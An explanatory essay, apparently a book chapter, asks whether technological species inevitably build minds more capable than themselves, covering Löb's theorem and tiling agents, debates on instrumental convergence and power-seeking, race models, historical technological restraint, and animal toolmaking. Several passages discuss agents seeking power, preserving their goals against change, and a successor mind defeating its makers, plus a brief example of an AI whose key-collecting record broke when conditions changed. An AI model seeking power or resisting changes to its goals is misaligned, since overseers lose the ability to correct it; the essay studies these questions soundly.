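To estimate the chance of shared goals, the maker has to judge a mind whose thinking it can't fully follow. The novelist Vernor Vinge faced a version of this problem because he couldn't write down exactly what a superhuman character would think without being that intelligent himself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, used the name *Vingean reflection* for the general problem of how an agent can reason reliably about a successor whose particular decisions it can't predict.

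Being unable to predict exactly what a successor will do doesn't necessarily rule out building one. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, a maker could try to show that its successor will act only for good reasons.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI studied an extreme case, in which an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and will approve its own successor in turn. They called such agents *tiling agents*, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Before building, the agent has to prove that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same proof system, the agent has to use that system to prove that the system itself is reliable.

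A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. For any system *T* that includes basic arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

where □*P* means "*T* can prove *P*". So the system can establish "if I can prove this, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. If it could establish this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including the false ones. The agent can vouch for a successor with a weaker system of proof, but that successor can vouch only for one that is weaker still. If the first agent's system is strong enough for ten such steps, the line ends after ten generations.

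Researchers later found partial ways around the problem. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A reasoner using it comes to trust its own future judgements. But the method needs an impractical amount of computing, and trusting one's own later beliefs is easier than trusting a new agent with its own goals.

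Löb's theorem rules out one kind of certainty, but makers may not need it. Patients trust surgeons without proving anything about them, and in the starting case a probability of just over a third is enough. Makers can also check some of a stronger mind's work without trusting it, as mathematicians did in November 2026 when they ran proof checkers on Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For everything else they have to rely on its record, which may not hold when conditions change. The AI that collected keys had an excellent record until the researchers changed the number of chests.

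### How much does usefulness predict?

Several philosophers now doubt that convergence predicts as much as Omohundro and Bostrom supposed. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that something would help an agent reach its goals, and that the agent is likely to pursue it. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), illustrates the same distinction with an example. A billion dollars would help him do many things he wants, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

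Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Every way the world could turn out gets a random value, independent of the others, and Sia picks the option with the highest expected value. If she has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. So the mathematics gives no general reason to expect her to choose greater intelligence over, say, carrying on as before.

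With three or more options, Sia is slightly more likely to choose one with predictable results. An option that could lead to many different outcomes averages good ones with bad ones, so it is seldom the best or worst choice. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances that she chooses each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29%. Sia can't easily foresee what she would do with a better mind, so this bias, if anything, makes her less likely to improve her own. It should reduce her chance of building a separate one at least as much.

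Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose someone offers Sia five prizes, one a day, and she can take only one. If her desires are random, the first prize is her favourite one time in five, so she waits four times in five. He also finds that in many decisions she tends to preserve her desires. If she keeps them, she can choose between two outcomes later, while changing them would commit her to a third. If the values of the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best outcome is one of the first two two-thirds of the time. This tendency counts against building successors, since a maker that wants its present desires to prevail has reason to fear a stronger mind with different ones.

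Gallow's assumptions can be challenged, and he told critics that they should object to how he spreads probabilities over Sia's desires. Real desires come in patterns. For example, someone who wants malaria gone wants it gone however next year turns out, and better thinking would help in most of those outcomes. Intelligence also helps with thousands of later choices, which a model of a single decision leaves out.

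In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of convergence, concluding that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that agents tend to seek power. But we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know what it wants. He thinks convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which resembles Bostrom's special case. A civilisation that already controls its planet could either gain power by building a more capable mind or lose all the power it has.

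Agents also have more than one goal, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something that helps with one goal may not help with the whole set. A society might want faster science and also want to keep making its own decisions, and a more capable mind could help with the first while undermining the second. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents may value keeping their options open without being willing to give up everything else for it.

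A stranger objection concerns the claim that rational agents protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent which drops a goal is at no time failing to pursue a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer has the goal, and she leaves the wall unfinished. They argue that she never acted irrationally in pursuing her ends, because she worked towards the goal for as long as she had it.

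Critics in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and knows that her decision will prevent it. Southan answered that a failure is irrelevant to a goal that the agent will no longer have when the failure happens. The critics have the stronger argument if having a goal includes caring about later outcomes, as it normally does for people who plan.

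Even if Southan and colleagues are right, their argument wouldn't remove the risk in building a successor. Marian isn't disappointed because she no longer wants a blue wall, but the maker of a separate mind keeps its own goals and may see the new mind defeat them. The argument would apply only if the maker came to share its successor's goals. People do something like this when they have children. Bostrom notes that people who decide to become parents may expect to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children yet.

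### Children, curiosity and prestige

Sia's desires are random, but those of a biological species are not. Bostrom wouldn't be surprised if intelligent aliens, having evolved, cared about food, injury, predators and protecting their offspring. Members of a social species might also be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputations. Some motives of this kind could lead a species to build more capable minds even when their usefulness alone would not.

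Affection for a successor, curiosity and prestige can all lower the threshold for building. If makers would love a successor as parents love a child, its success is worth something to them even when it doesn't share their goals. If they value such a successor at 80 units instead of 0, the threshold in the starting case falls from 33% to 9%. If they value it at more than 100, they have reason to build at any odds. Builders can also satisfy their curiosity or gain prestige whatever happens afterwards. If the act of building is worth 40 units to them, the threshold in the starting case falls to 20%.

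Moravec's hope that people would take pride in their machine descendants appeals to the parental motive. Many parents want their children to do better than they did. Natural selection explains why animals care for young that carry their genes. Machines carry none, but evolved feelings often extend beyond the cases that produced them, as when people adopt unrelated children or dote on dogs. Salib similarly notes that evolution produced creatures who want food and sex but had no idea of genetic fitness until Darwin's time.

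A species can reproduce without wanting its offspring to surpass it. Octopuses are clever, but in most species the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she never raises her young. A species probably needs more contact between old and young than that to accumulate technology over generations, but its teachers could pass on their skills without feeling any special pride when a pupil outdoes them. Even parents who want their children to surpass them rarely want those children to take their home.

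Curiosity probably has a wider basis, since any animal that learns can benefit from exploring before it knows what it will find. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys would repeatedly take apart mechanical puzzles without a food reward. In people, curiosity can outweigh fear. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, said in 2015 that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. According to *The New Yorker*, when Bostrom asked why he worked on it anyway, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

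The wish to understand thought is a more specific form of curiosity. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. On that view, people can test a theory of how minds work by building a mind. Social animals gain a lot from predicting one another, so curiosity about how others think may be common among them and much weaker in a solitary species. But a mind no more capable than its makers would be enough to test most theories.

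Prestige seems the most likely of these motives to be widespread among technological species. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that people defer to those with outstanding skills because deference gets them close enough to learn. Members of any technological civilisation have to learn from one another, and they do better if they can identify the best individuals to learn from. Something like prestige could therefore arise on many planets, even in species without other distinctively human traits.

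| Motive | What it seems to depend on | Could a less capable mind satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring that surpass their parents | Long parental care, and affection that extends beyond kin | No |
| Curiosity | Learning in a varied environment | Often |
| Understanding thought | Curiosity, and a social life in which other minds matter | Mostly |
| Prestige | Learning from skilled individuals | Yes, until someone has already built one |

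Prestige is one reason to build a machine more capable than its makers. Credit goes mainly to whoever does something first, so once one group has built a machine as capable as its makers, the next group has to go further to earn as much credit. Beating the world chess champion brought IBM fame in 1997, and nobody would get the same attention for doing it now.

What people admire can also change, and they sometimes honour those who refuse. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb. His former colleagues finished the American bomb without him within a year. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

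## Does rivalry make the step unavoidable?

Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project, but his colleagues carried on and built the atomic bomb. Many people expect that whenever someone declines to build more capable minds, others will likewise carry on without them. If they are right, a few rivals who fear one another are enough to make a species take this step, and the motives of most of its members hardly matter.

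### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton gave Patel a four-part argument that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". First, no government or organisation decides for all of humanity, and people disagree about how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

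| Premise | Whom it concerns | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No single authority decides for everyone | Humans at present | Nobody stops the builders |
| Researchers will work out how intelligence works | Any civilisation that keeps doing research | General minds prove buildable |
| They won't stop at their own level | Any civilisation, if nobody stops them | Someone builds a more capable mind |
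| The most intelligent gain resources and power | Any civilisation that has built such minds | The new minds take over |

The premise about authority is a fact about human politics that could change. In his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends decentralised cooperation over fear-based centralised control of AI. His argument therefore rests partly on a political arrangement that he also defends, and people who disagree with him could try to change it.

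The lack of a world government doesn't rule out agreement either. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. Good substitutes for those chemicals soon became available, which made agreement much easier than it would be for AI.

The argument may not require researchers to understand intelligence, since engineers have built today's language models without fully understanding them. Research is unlikely to stall exactly at the makers' own level, because machines don't have many of the limits that brains have. But whether researchers go beyond that level also depends on whether anyone stops them, which is a political question.

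The premise about power concerns what happens after someone has built a more capable mind. Humans have far more power than chimpanzees, but among humans the cleverest people seldom hold the most power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, for example, had little say in its use. A large gap in intelligence may matter more than a small one, but power also depends on institutions and on who wants it.

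Sutton's conclusion also includes augmented humans. A society whose members improved their own brains with AI would fulfil his prediction, even if it never made a separate system more capable than its makers.

### Competition as a filter

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought agreement would fail and progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so great that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected competition to weaken safety rules, because a machine with strict rules would be less able than one without them.

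Vinge's argument is persuasive partly because it works one step at a time. Nobody has to decide to build a superhuman mind. A bank automates its fraud checks, an army automates its radar, and each gains something before the next step. But the argument only works if the builder gains the advantage, and Vinge also thought that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. A government that believed him on both points would see such a machine as a danger to itself as well as to its enemies, and would have little reason to hurry. Vinge therefore has to assume that competitors underestimate the danger, or that they can't tell which step will be dangerous.

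Vinge called the outcome a consequence of "humans' natural competitiveness". Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives an account that depends less on human nature. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he says that two opposing groups of scholars are both partly right. Writers of the 1960s to 1980s, such as Langdon Winner, described technology as a force with its own momentum. Later sociologists studied particular inventions and found people arguing, trying approaches that failed and making choices. Nobody could have known in advance what the bicycle would look like, for example. Dafoe thinks that choices that look free when studied individually can still add up to a steady trend over centuries.

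He explains the trend by selection. Technology gives societies new options, and military and economic competition pushes societies to take them. Societies are free to refuse a powerful technology, but those that adopt it tend to grow richer and stronger, and those that refuse may lose their independence. A stage can therefore become widespread even if it makes most people worse off. For example, the evidence suggests that the typical person's health and welfare fell after people took up farming, and stayed lower until the Industrial Revolution. Yet farming supports many more people on the same land, so farmers outnumbered their neighbours and spread.

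Dafoe's most dramatic case is Japan. Its rulers had restricted foreign contact for two centuries when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steam warships in 1853. Within 15 years, a new government had taken power and begun to modernise the country rapidly. China faced similar pressure and responded very differently. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) contrasts Japan's success in modernising its state with the failure of China's Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912. Competition doesn't make every society modernise, but Dafoe's account needs only some to do so and put pressure on the rest.

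The kind of selection he describes also requires several societies that can threaten or outcompete one another. It would have little effect on a planet with one government, or on one where mountains and oceans kept societies apart.

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom made a similar prediction without relying on rivalry. His *technological completion conjecture* is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Societies don't have to pursue every technology at once for this to happen, because general progress makes a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. Suppose building a more capable mind costs $10 billion today and the price halves every two years. After 20 years it would cost about $10 million, and after 40 years about $10,000.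 A ban would at first have to restrain a few governments and large companies, but later almost anyone with savings.

Dafoe describes the same thing in the history of AI. Some of the main ideas behind neural networks came decades before computers were fast enough to use them well. Once computing was cheap, so many students could experiment that someone would probably have found those ideas soon even without the earlier work.

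Bostrom says his conjecture could be false if a physically possible capability is too difficult ever to reach, or if people never develop a technology that they could have developed. He also cautions that people who have a capability need not use it. A civilisation could know how to build a more capable mind and never build one. The conjecture could still be true in that case, but the civilisation would count against the wider claim that nearly all technological civilisations build such minds.

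The falling price is also partly a choice, because it depends on people continuing to work on the technology or something closely related to it. A ban on AI research would slow the fall. But a society that banned only the most advanced AI would still want faster computers for weather forecasts and films, and those computers would make the banned AI cheaper to build every year.

### A race between builders

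*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI might affect safety. Chance gives each team a skill level between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses how much care to take, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

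A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's skill, including its own. They then all choose the same level of care, *s*. If one team cuts its care by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut has only added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

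$$\frac{s \times e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{e \times n}$$

with a maximum of 1. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a care level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If skill matters twice as much (*µ* = 2), two hostile teams take full precautions, because cutting corners gains them too little.

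The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

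The race is more dangerous when teams know their own skill or their rivals', which the three authors found surprising. A team that knows it has little skill takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In every column of the table, the race is safer when the teams are friendlier to each other.

In the model, every team must build and can choose only how carefully, so the model shows how dangerous a race could be but not that there has to be one. Allowing teams to drop out can change the outcome. With five teams, half enmity and no knowledge of skill, a team that stays in can expect a value of 0.24. If it leaves, the other four take more care, and it can expect 0.25. A team also gains by leaving when there are four teams or three. Once only two are left, both take full precautions and neither gains by leaving. With full enmity, no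 team drops out, because a rival's success is worth nothing to it.

Some team still builds the AI in every version of the model, because the model assumes a team without rivals can make its AI completely safe by taking enough care. If nobody knew how to make such an AI safe, a lone team might be better off not building it.

### What a rival does to the odds

In the starting case, a rational maker gets 100 units for building nothing, 300 for building a successor that shares its goals and 0 for building a hostile one. Building is the better choice only if the chance of shared goals exceeds one-third. If a rival is certain to build first when the maker holds back, and this would leave the maker only 20 units, the threshold falls to about 7%.

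The maker usually can't be certain what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will build with probability *q*, holding back is worth 100 − 80*q* on average. The table shows how high *q* must be before building looks better, assuming the maker can finish first.

| Chance that the successor shares its maker's goals | Average value of building | Building pays if the chance that the rival builds exceeds |
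|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | Never pays |
| 10% | 30 | 87.5% |
| 20% | 60 | 50% |
| 30% | 90 | 12.5% |
| 40% | 120 | Always pays |

In this example, rivalry changes the decision only when the chance of shared goals is between 7% and 33%. Below 7%, even a frightened maker does better to hold back. Above 33%, a maker with no rivals would build too, though it could wait for better odds, which a maker with rivals often can't do.

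Within that range, two rivals face an assurance game, in which neither wants to build as long as it trusts the other to hold back. If the chance of shared goals is 10% and both hold back, each gets 100 units. If both build and each has an even chance of finishing first, each can expect only about 25. An agreement between them therefore needs inspections good enough to convince each side that the other is complying, but it doesn't need severe punishments. This is more hopeful than an arms race in which each side wants to build regardless of what the other does.

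The figure of 20 units may also overstate the benefit of beating the rival, because if a hostile machine would kill everyone, who built it does not matter.

### Technologies that people refused

The strongest evidence against inevitability would be a technology that rivals badly wanted but never built. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable.

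AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has collected cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering (here, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet), and human challenge trials (in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine).

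Societies have sometimes held back from technologies that promised large benefits. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Challenge trials might have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the restraint on challenge trials to 1974, when a US law created ethics boards for medical research.

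AI Impacts suggests that such restraint works partly because people blame regulators for approving something harmful, but seldom for blocking something useful. Restraint can also reinforce itself. The cost of nuclear plants fell steadily until about 1970, when regulation and protests reduced the number being built. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs became another reason not to build them.

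The group's main doubt is about who would have received the money. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no country or company could have kept most of those trillions. A country that gives up nuclear power pays more for electricity, but that doesn't lead its neighbours to conquer it. These cases show that societies can forgo great wealth for decades, but they are weaker evidence about what societies do when refusal might leave them unable to resist a rival.

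Japan's retreat from firearms looks like a better test, but military demand for guns fell there chiefly because the wars had ended. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. The American writer Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, the country deliberately went back to the sword. Historians have disputed his account almost since the book appeared. The shoguns restricted gunmaking, but their government and the regional lords kept guns in their armouries. The historian David Howell has shown that peasants also owned large numbers of guns, mainly to protect crops from wild animals.

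On that reading, the Japanese gave up very little. With one dominant government and no immediate foreign threat, better guns offered nobody much advantage for nearly 240 years. When Perry's ships arrived, the advantage became obvious and the restraint ended. The case supports Dafoe's view that competition drives adoption, but also suggests that a technology can barely advance for centuries where competition is weak.

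Human cloning has tempted states much less. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. Dozens of countries forbid the cloning of babies, and nobody has shown convincingly that one has been born. But as with genetic enhancement, a country that refuses gives up almost nothing, because a cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up and would then be much like a younger twin of the original.

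Nuclear weapons offered far more. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. Most countries promised not to acquire them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This record is impressive, but many of the countries that abstained were protected by a nuclear-armed ally, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired the weapons since the treaty took effect. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

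All of this restraint came after someone had built the bomb. If the same happened with more capable minds, treaties might limit their number and use, but the civilisation would still have built one.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the convention that bans them took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The convention had no inspection system, so the cheating went on for years. But the countries that complied don't seem to have suffered much. Germs are slow and unpredictable weapons, and the United States already had nuclear ones.

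| Technology | Advantage forgone | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, spread across the world | Since 1974, though research on it grew rapidly after 2006 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Decades, but Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out in 2025 |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Since 1974, with some exceptions |
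| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Small until 1853 | Up to 240 years, if it was restraint at all |
| Cloned babies | Very small | About 30 years |
| Nuclear weapons, in states without them | Large for a threatened state without allies | Over 55 years, with several exceptions |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Over 50 years, with at least one huge breach |

None of these cases shows rivals refusing a decisive advantage before anyone had it. The closest example may be the cobalt bomb. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described how a hydrogen bomb surrounded by cobalt could spread enough radioactive dust to kill everyone on Earth. No state is known to have built one, although the superpowers built tens of thousands of other nuclear weapons. A weapon that would also kill its owner's population is of little use except as a threat. Whether rivals would refuse to build a more capable mind may therefore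 depend on whether they think they could control it or expect it to destroy them too.

Most of these restraints are also young compared with the thousands of years a civilisation might last. If we assume that we are seeing a 50-year-old ban at a random moment in its life, the chance that it lasts another 1,000 years is 50/(50 + 1,000), or about 5%. This rough rule ignores everything else we know about the ban, so it deserves little weight, but it illustrates why fifty years of success is weak evidence that a ban will last another thousand.

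### Attempts to slow AI

People are now trying to restrain AI itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. In the institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation.

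Even if the campaigners' survey overstates opposition, a large majority of Americans seem to want at least a delay, but they haven't got one. A year after the statement, AI companies were still building more capable systems, including the one that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Companies have sometimes held back voluntarily. Anthropic had finished training the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway, much as Vinge would have predicted. Anthropic released Claude the following March. Its decision to wait still shows that a company can give up an early lead, which we would not expect on a strict reading of Vinge.

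Companies that wanted to slow down together could run into competition law, which normally protects customers by stopping rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. In this case, it may make a joint slowdown riskier for the companies than a race. A government could solve this by granting an exemption or imposing the limits itself. Because the obstacle comes from human law, other civilisations need not face it.

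A government that wanted to restrain AI would have some advantages over one trying to stop biological weapons. The most advanced AI needs vast numbers of specialised chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest of them. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, and that a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. Controls on more capable minds might therefore not be able to tolerate the occasional failure that controls on nuclear power can.

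### Does believing in the race create it?

Fisher and Severini give a different explanation of why companies and governments keep pursuing general AI. Those who believe it is inevitable want to build it first, so they invest heavily, which makes it more likely. Fisher and Severini argue that if general AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because "enough powerful competitors" have come to believe that it is. If more people recognised how uncertain these predictions are, governments and companies would have more freedom to choose.

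The table of rivals' odds shows how this could happen. A maker that sees a 20% chance of shared goals holds back if it thinks its rival is 40% likely to build, but builds if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to, even though the machines, profits and dangers are the same in both cases. If two such makers each read a persuasive article arguing that building is inevitable, both might start, and each would then take the other's project as proof that the article was right.

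The atomic bomb supports this explanation only in part. Fear of a German bomb started the American project, although Germany never came close to building one. By late 1944 the Americans had good evidence of this, but Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. A false belief may start a race that money, careers and other enemies can keep going after people learn the truth.

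Dafoe also disputes that talk of inevitability takes away people's power to choose. He warns against giving those who want to shape history "a naive model of what's possible", because they may then waste their effort on changes that competition will cancel out. He would prefer them to influence who develops a technology, how, and for what purpose first. The disagreement is partly about what drives the competition. A change of expectations could slow AI companies down if they compete mainly because they expect to be overtaken, but if they compete because each new model earns money from customers, they will go on whatever they believe about the distant future.

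Both causes seem to be at work in AI. Customers already pay for useful models, whatever theory of history they hold. But companies have spent far more on data centres than present sales alone would justify, and that extra spending depends on expectations. Fisher and Severini are therefore probably right about the speed of the race, but it is less clear that the race would end if people stopped believing in it.

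### A species with one government

The opening premise of Sutton's argument would be false on a planet with a single effective government. Without rivals, the original threshold of one-third would apply instead of 7%. The government could delay the decision for centuries while its researchers worked on alignment, losing only the benefits it could have had sooner. It could also monitor every chip factory without negotiating for access.

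Such a government might arise through conquest, through a treaty after a terrible war, or because of the species' biology. If natural selection had acted mainly on huge colonies of close relatives, as it has in some ants, the members might cooperate easily. But ants of different colonies often fight to the death, so strong loyalty within groups need not unite a planet.

Unity wouldn't guarantee restraint. A united government has nobody outside to stop it from making a mistake, and one enthusiastic ruler could order a more capable mind built without opposition. Officials might want such a mind to help them watch for rebels. Factions within the government could race each other in secret. And if Bostrom is right about the falling cost of neglected technologies, the government would have to watch its people more and more closely as computers improved. It might eventually decide that a carefully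 built mind was less of a threat than a permanent police state.

Restraint would also have to outlast the government's unity. Suppose a united planet never builds a more capable mind while it stays united, but has a 10% chance of breaking up in any century. Once it breaks up, the old pressures return. Its chance of staying united for thirty centuries is only about 4% (0.9³⁰). If its chance of breaking up were 1% per century, its chance of staying united that long would be about 74%.

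Even a small number of stable governments of this kind would matter, because near-universality allows few exceptions. If every divided civilisation builds more capable minds and half the united ones never do, the share that builds them falls below 95% once more than one civilisation in ten is united.

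## Would other intelligent species become technological?

Clever animals without electronics help to show how many kinds of species could become technological and how much those species would resemble us, though they don't count against the claim. If only sociable animals with hands, language and fire can develop electronics, other technological species probably have some of the motives and rivalries that have led humans to build AI. If solitary animals or insect-like colonies can develop electronics too, technological civilisations would vary more, and it would be less likely that 95% of them build minds more capable than their own. Strict requirements would make technological species rarer, but they would also make humans a better guide to the others.

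### Toolmakers with very different brains

New Caledonian crows are probably the best toolmakers among birds. *New Caledonian crows attend to multiple functional properties of complex tools* describes how, in the wild, they make hooked sticks from branched twigs and tear barbed strips from the edges of screw-pine leaves. They may get a large part of their daily calories by using tools, according to Jacobs, von Bayern and Osvath (2016) in *A novel tool-use mode in animals*.

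They also use tools on other tools. In 2007 Alex Taylor and colleagues at the University of Auckland put meat where crows could reach it only with a long stick, and put the long stick where they could reach it only with a short one. Six of the seven crows first used the short stick to try to get the long one, and four got the meat on their first trial. This falls short of Bergson's "tools to make tools", since fetching a tool is easier than making one, but the crows did have to work for a stick they couldn't eat before they could reach the meat.

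*Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether eight crows could build a tool from parts. The crows first used a long rod to push food along a track and out of a transparent box. The researchers then replaced the rods with pieces that were all too short, some of them hollow and others thin enough to fit inside the hollow ones. Four crows, which had never seen anyone join the pieces, put two together and got the food after handling the parts for four to six minutes. They began with a joined tool in 79% of trials when the food was out of reach of a single piece, and in 29% when it was within reach. One crow, Mango, went on to build tools from three and four pieces, which nobody had recorded before in any animal except humans.

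A century earlier, a captive chimpanzee named Sultan joined two bamboo poles to reach bananas. It took him over an hour, and a person had first shown him the hollow end by poking a finger into it. The crows did better, though half of them never joined any pieces. Von Bayern and colleagues think it unlikely that the crows discovered the method by accident, but they can't tell whether the successful ones pictured the finished tool before making it.

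Apes can plan ahead with tools. In a 2006 study by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, bonobos and orangutans chose a suitable tool, took it away with them and in some cases brought it back 14 hours later to get food. Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, wear sponges on their snouts while they search the sea floor for fish, and young dolphins mostly learn the habit from their mothers. In Indonesia, researchers have filmed octopuses carrying coconut shell halves across open sand and later fitting two together as a shelter.

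*Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) puts humans' last common ancestor with dolphins at about 85 million years ago, with birds at about 310 million years ago and with octopuses at about 600 million years ago. Those ancestors had small brains or hardly any brain. Flexible problem-solving has therefore probably evolved at least three times, in mammals, birds and octopuses.

### Long noses and large brains

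Building a radio takes much more than solving such problems. Frank Drake, who devised the Drake equation, told the astrophysicist Lineweaver that fossils showed brains growing steadily in all kinds of animals, so a planet with enough time could produce many intelligent species. Lineweaver calls this the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which apes learn to talk, farm and shoot once a nuclear war has ruined human civilisation.

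The usual measure of relative brain size is the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with that expected for its body size. The average living mammal scores 1 and humans score about 8. Our ancestors' scores rise sharply over the past 200 million years, but Lineweaver points out that we chose this trait because ours is extreme. He sketches the same graph for noses, and it rises just as sharply towards the elephant. Most lineages that split off from ours have kept roughly the same relative brain size since.

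Birds, dolphins, carnivores and hoofed animals are exceptions, since their brains grew after the split. Lineweaver answers that these animals started with an inheritance that aliens would lack. Dolphins and humans, for example, inherited the same basic head and brain, along with genes that could make the brain larger or smaller. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* makes the general point that two species in similar conditions are less likely to converge the more distantly they are related. Lineweaver's answer works well for dolphins but less well for octopuses, which have been evolving separately from us for as long as almost any animal with a brain.

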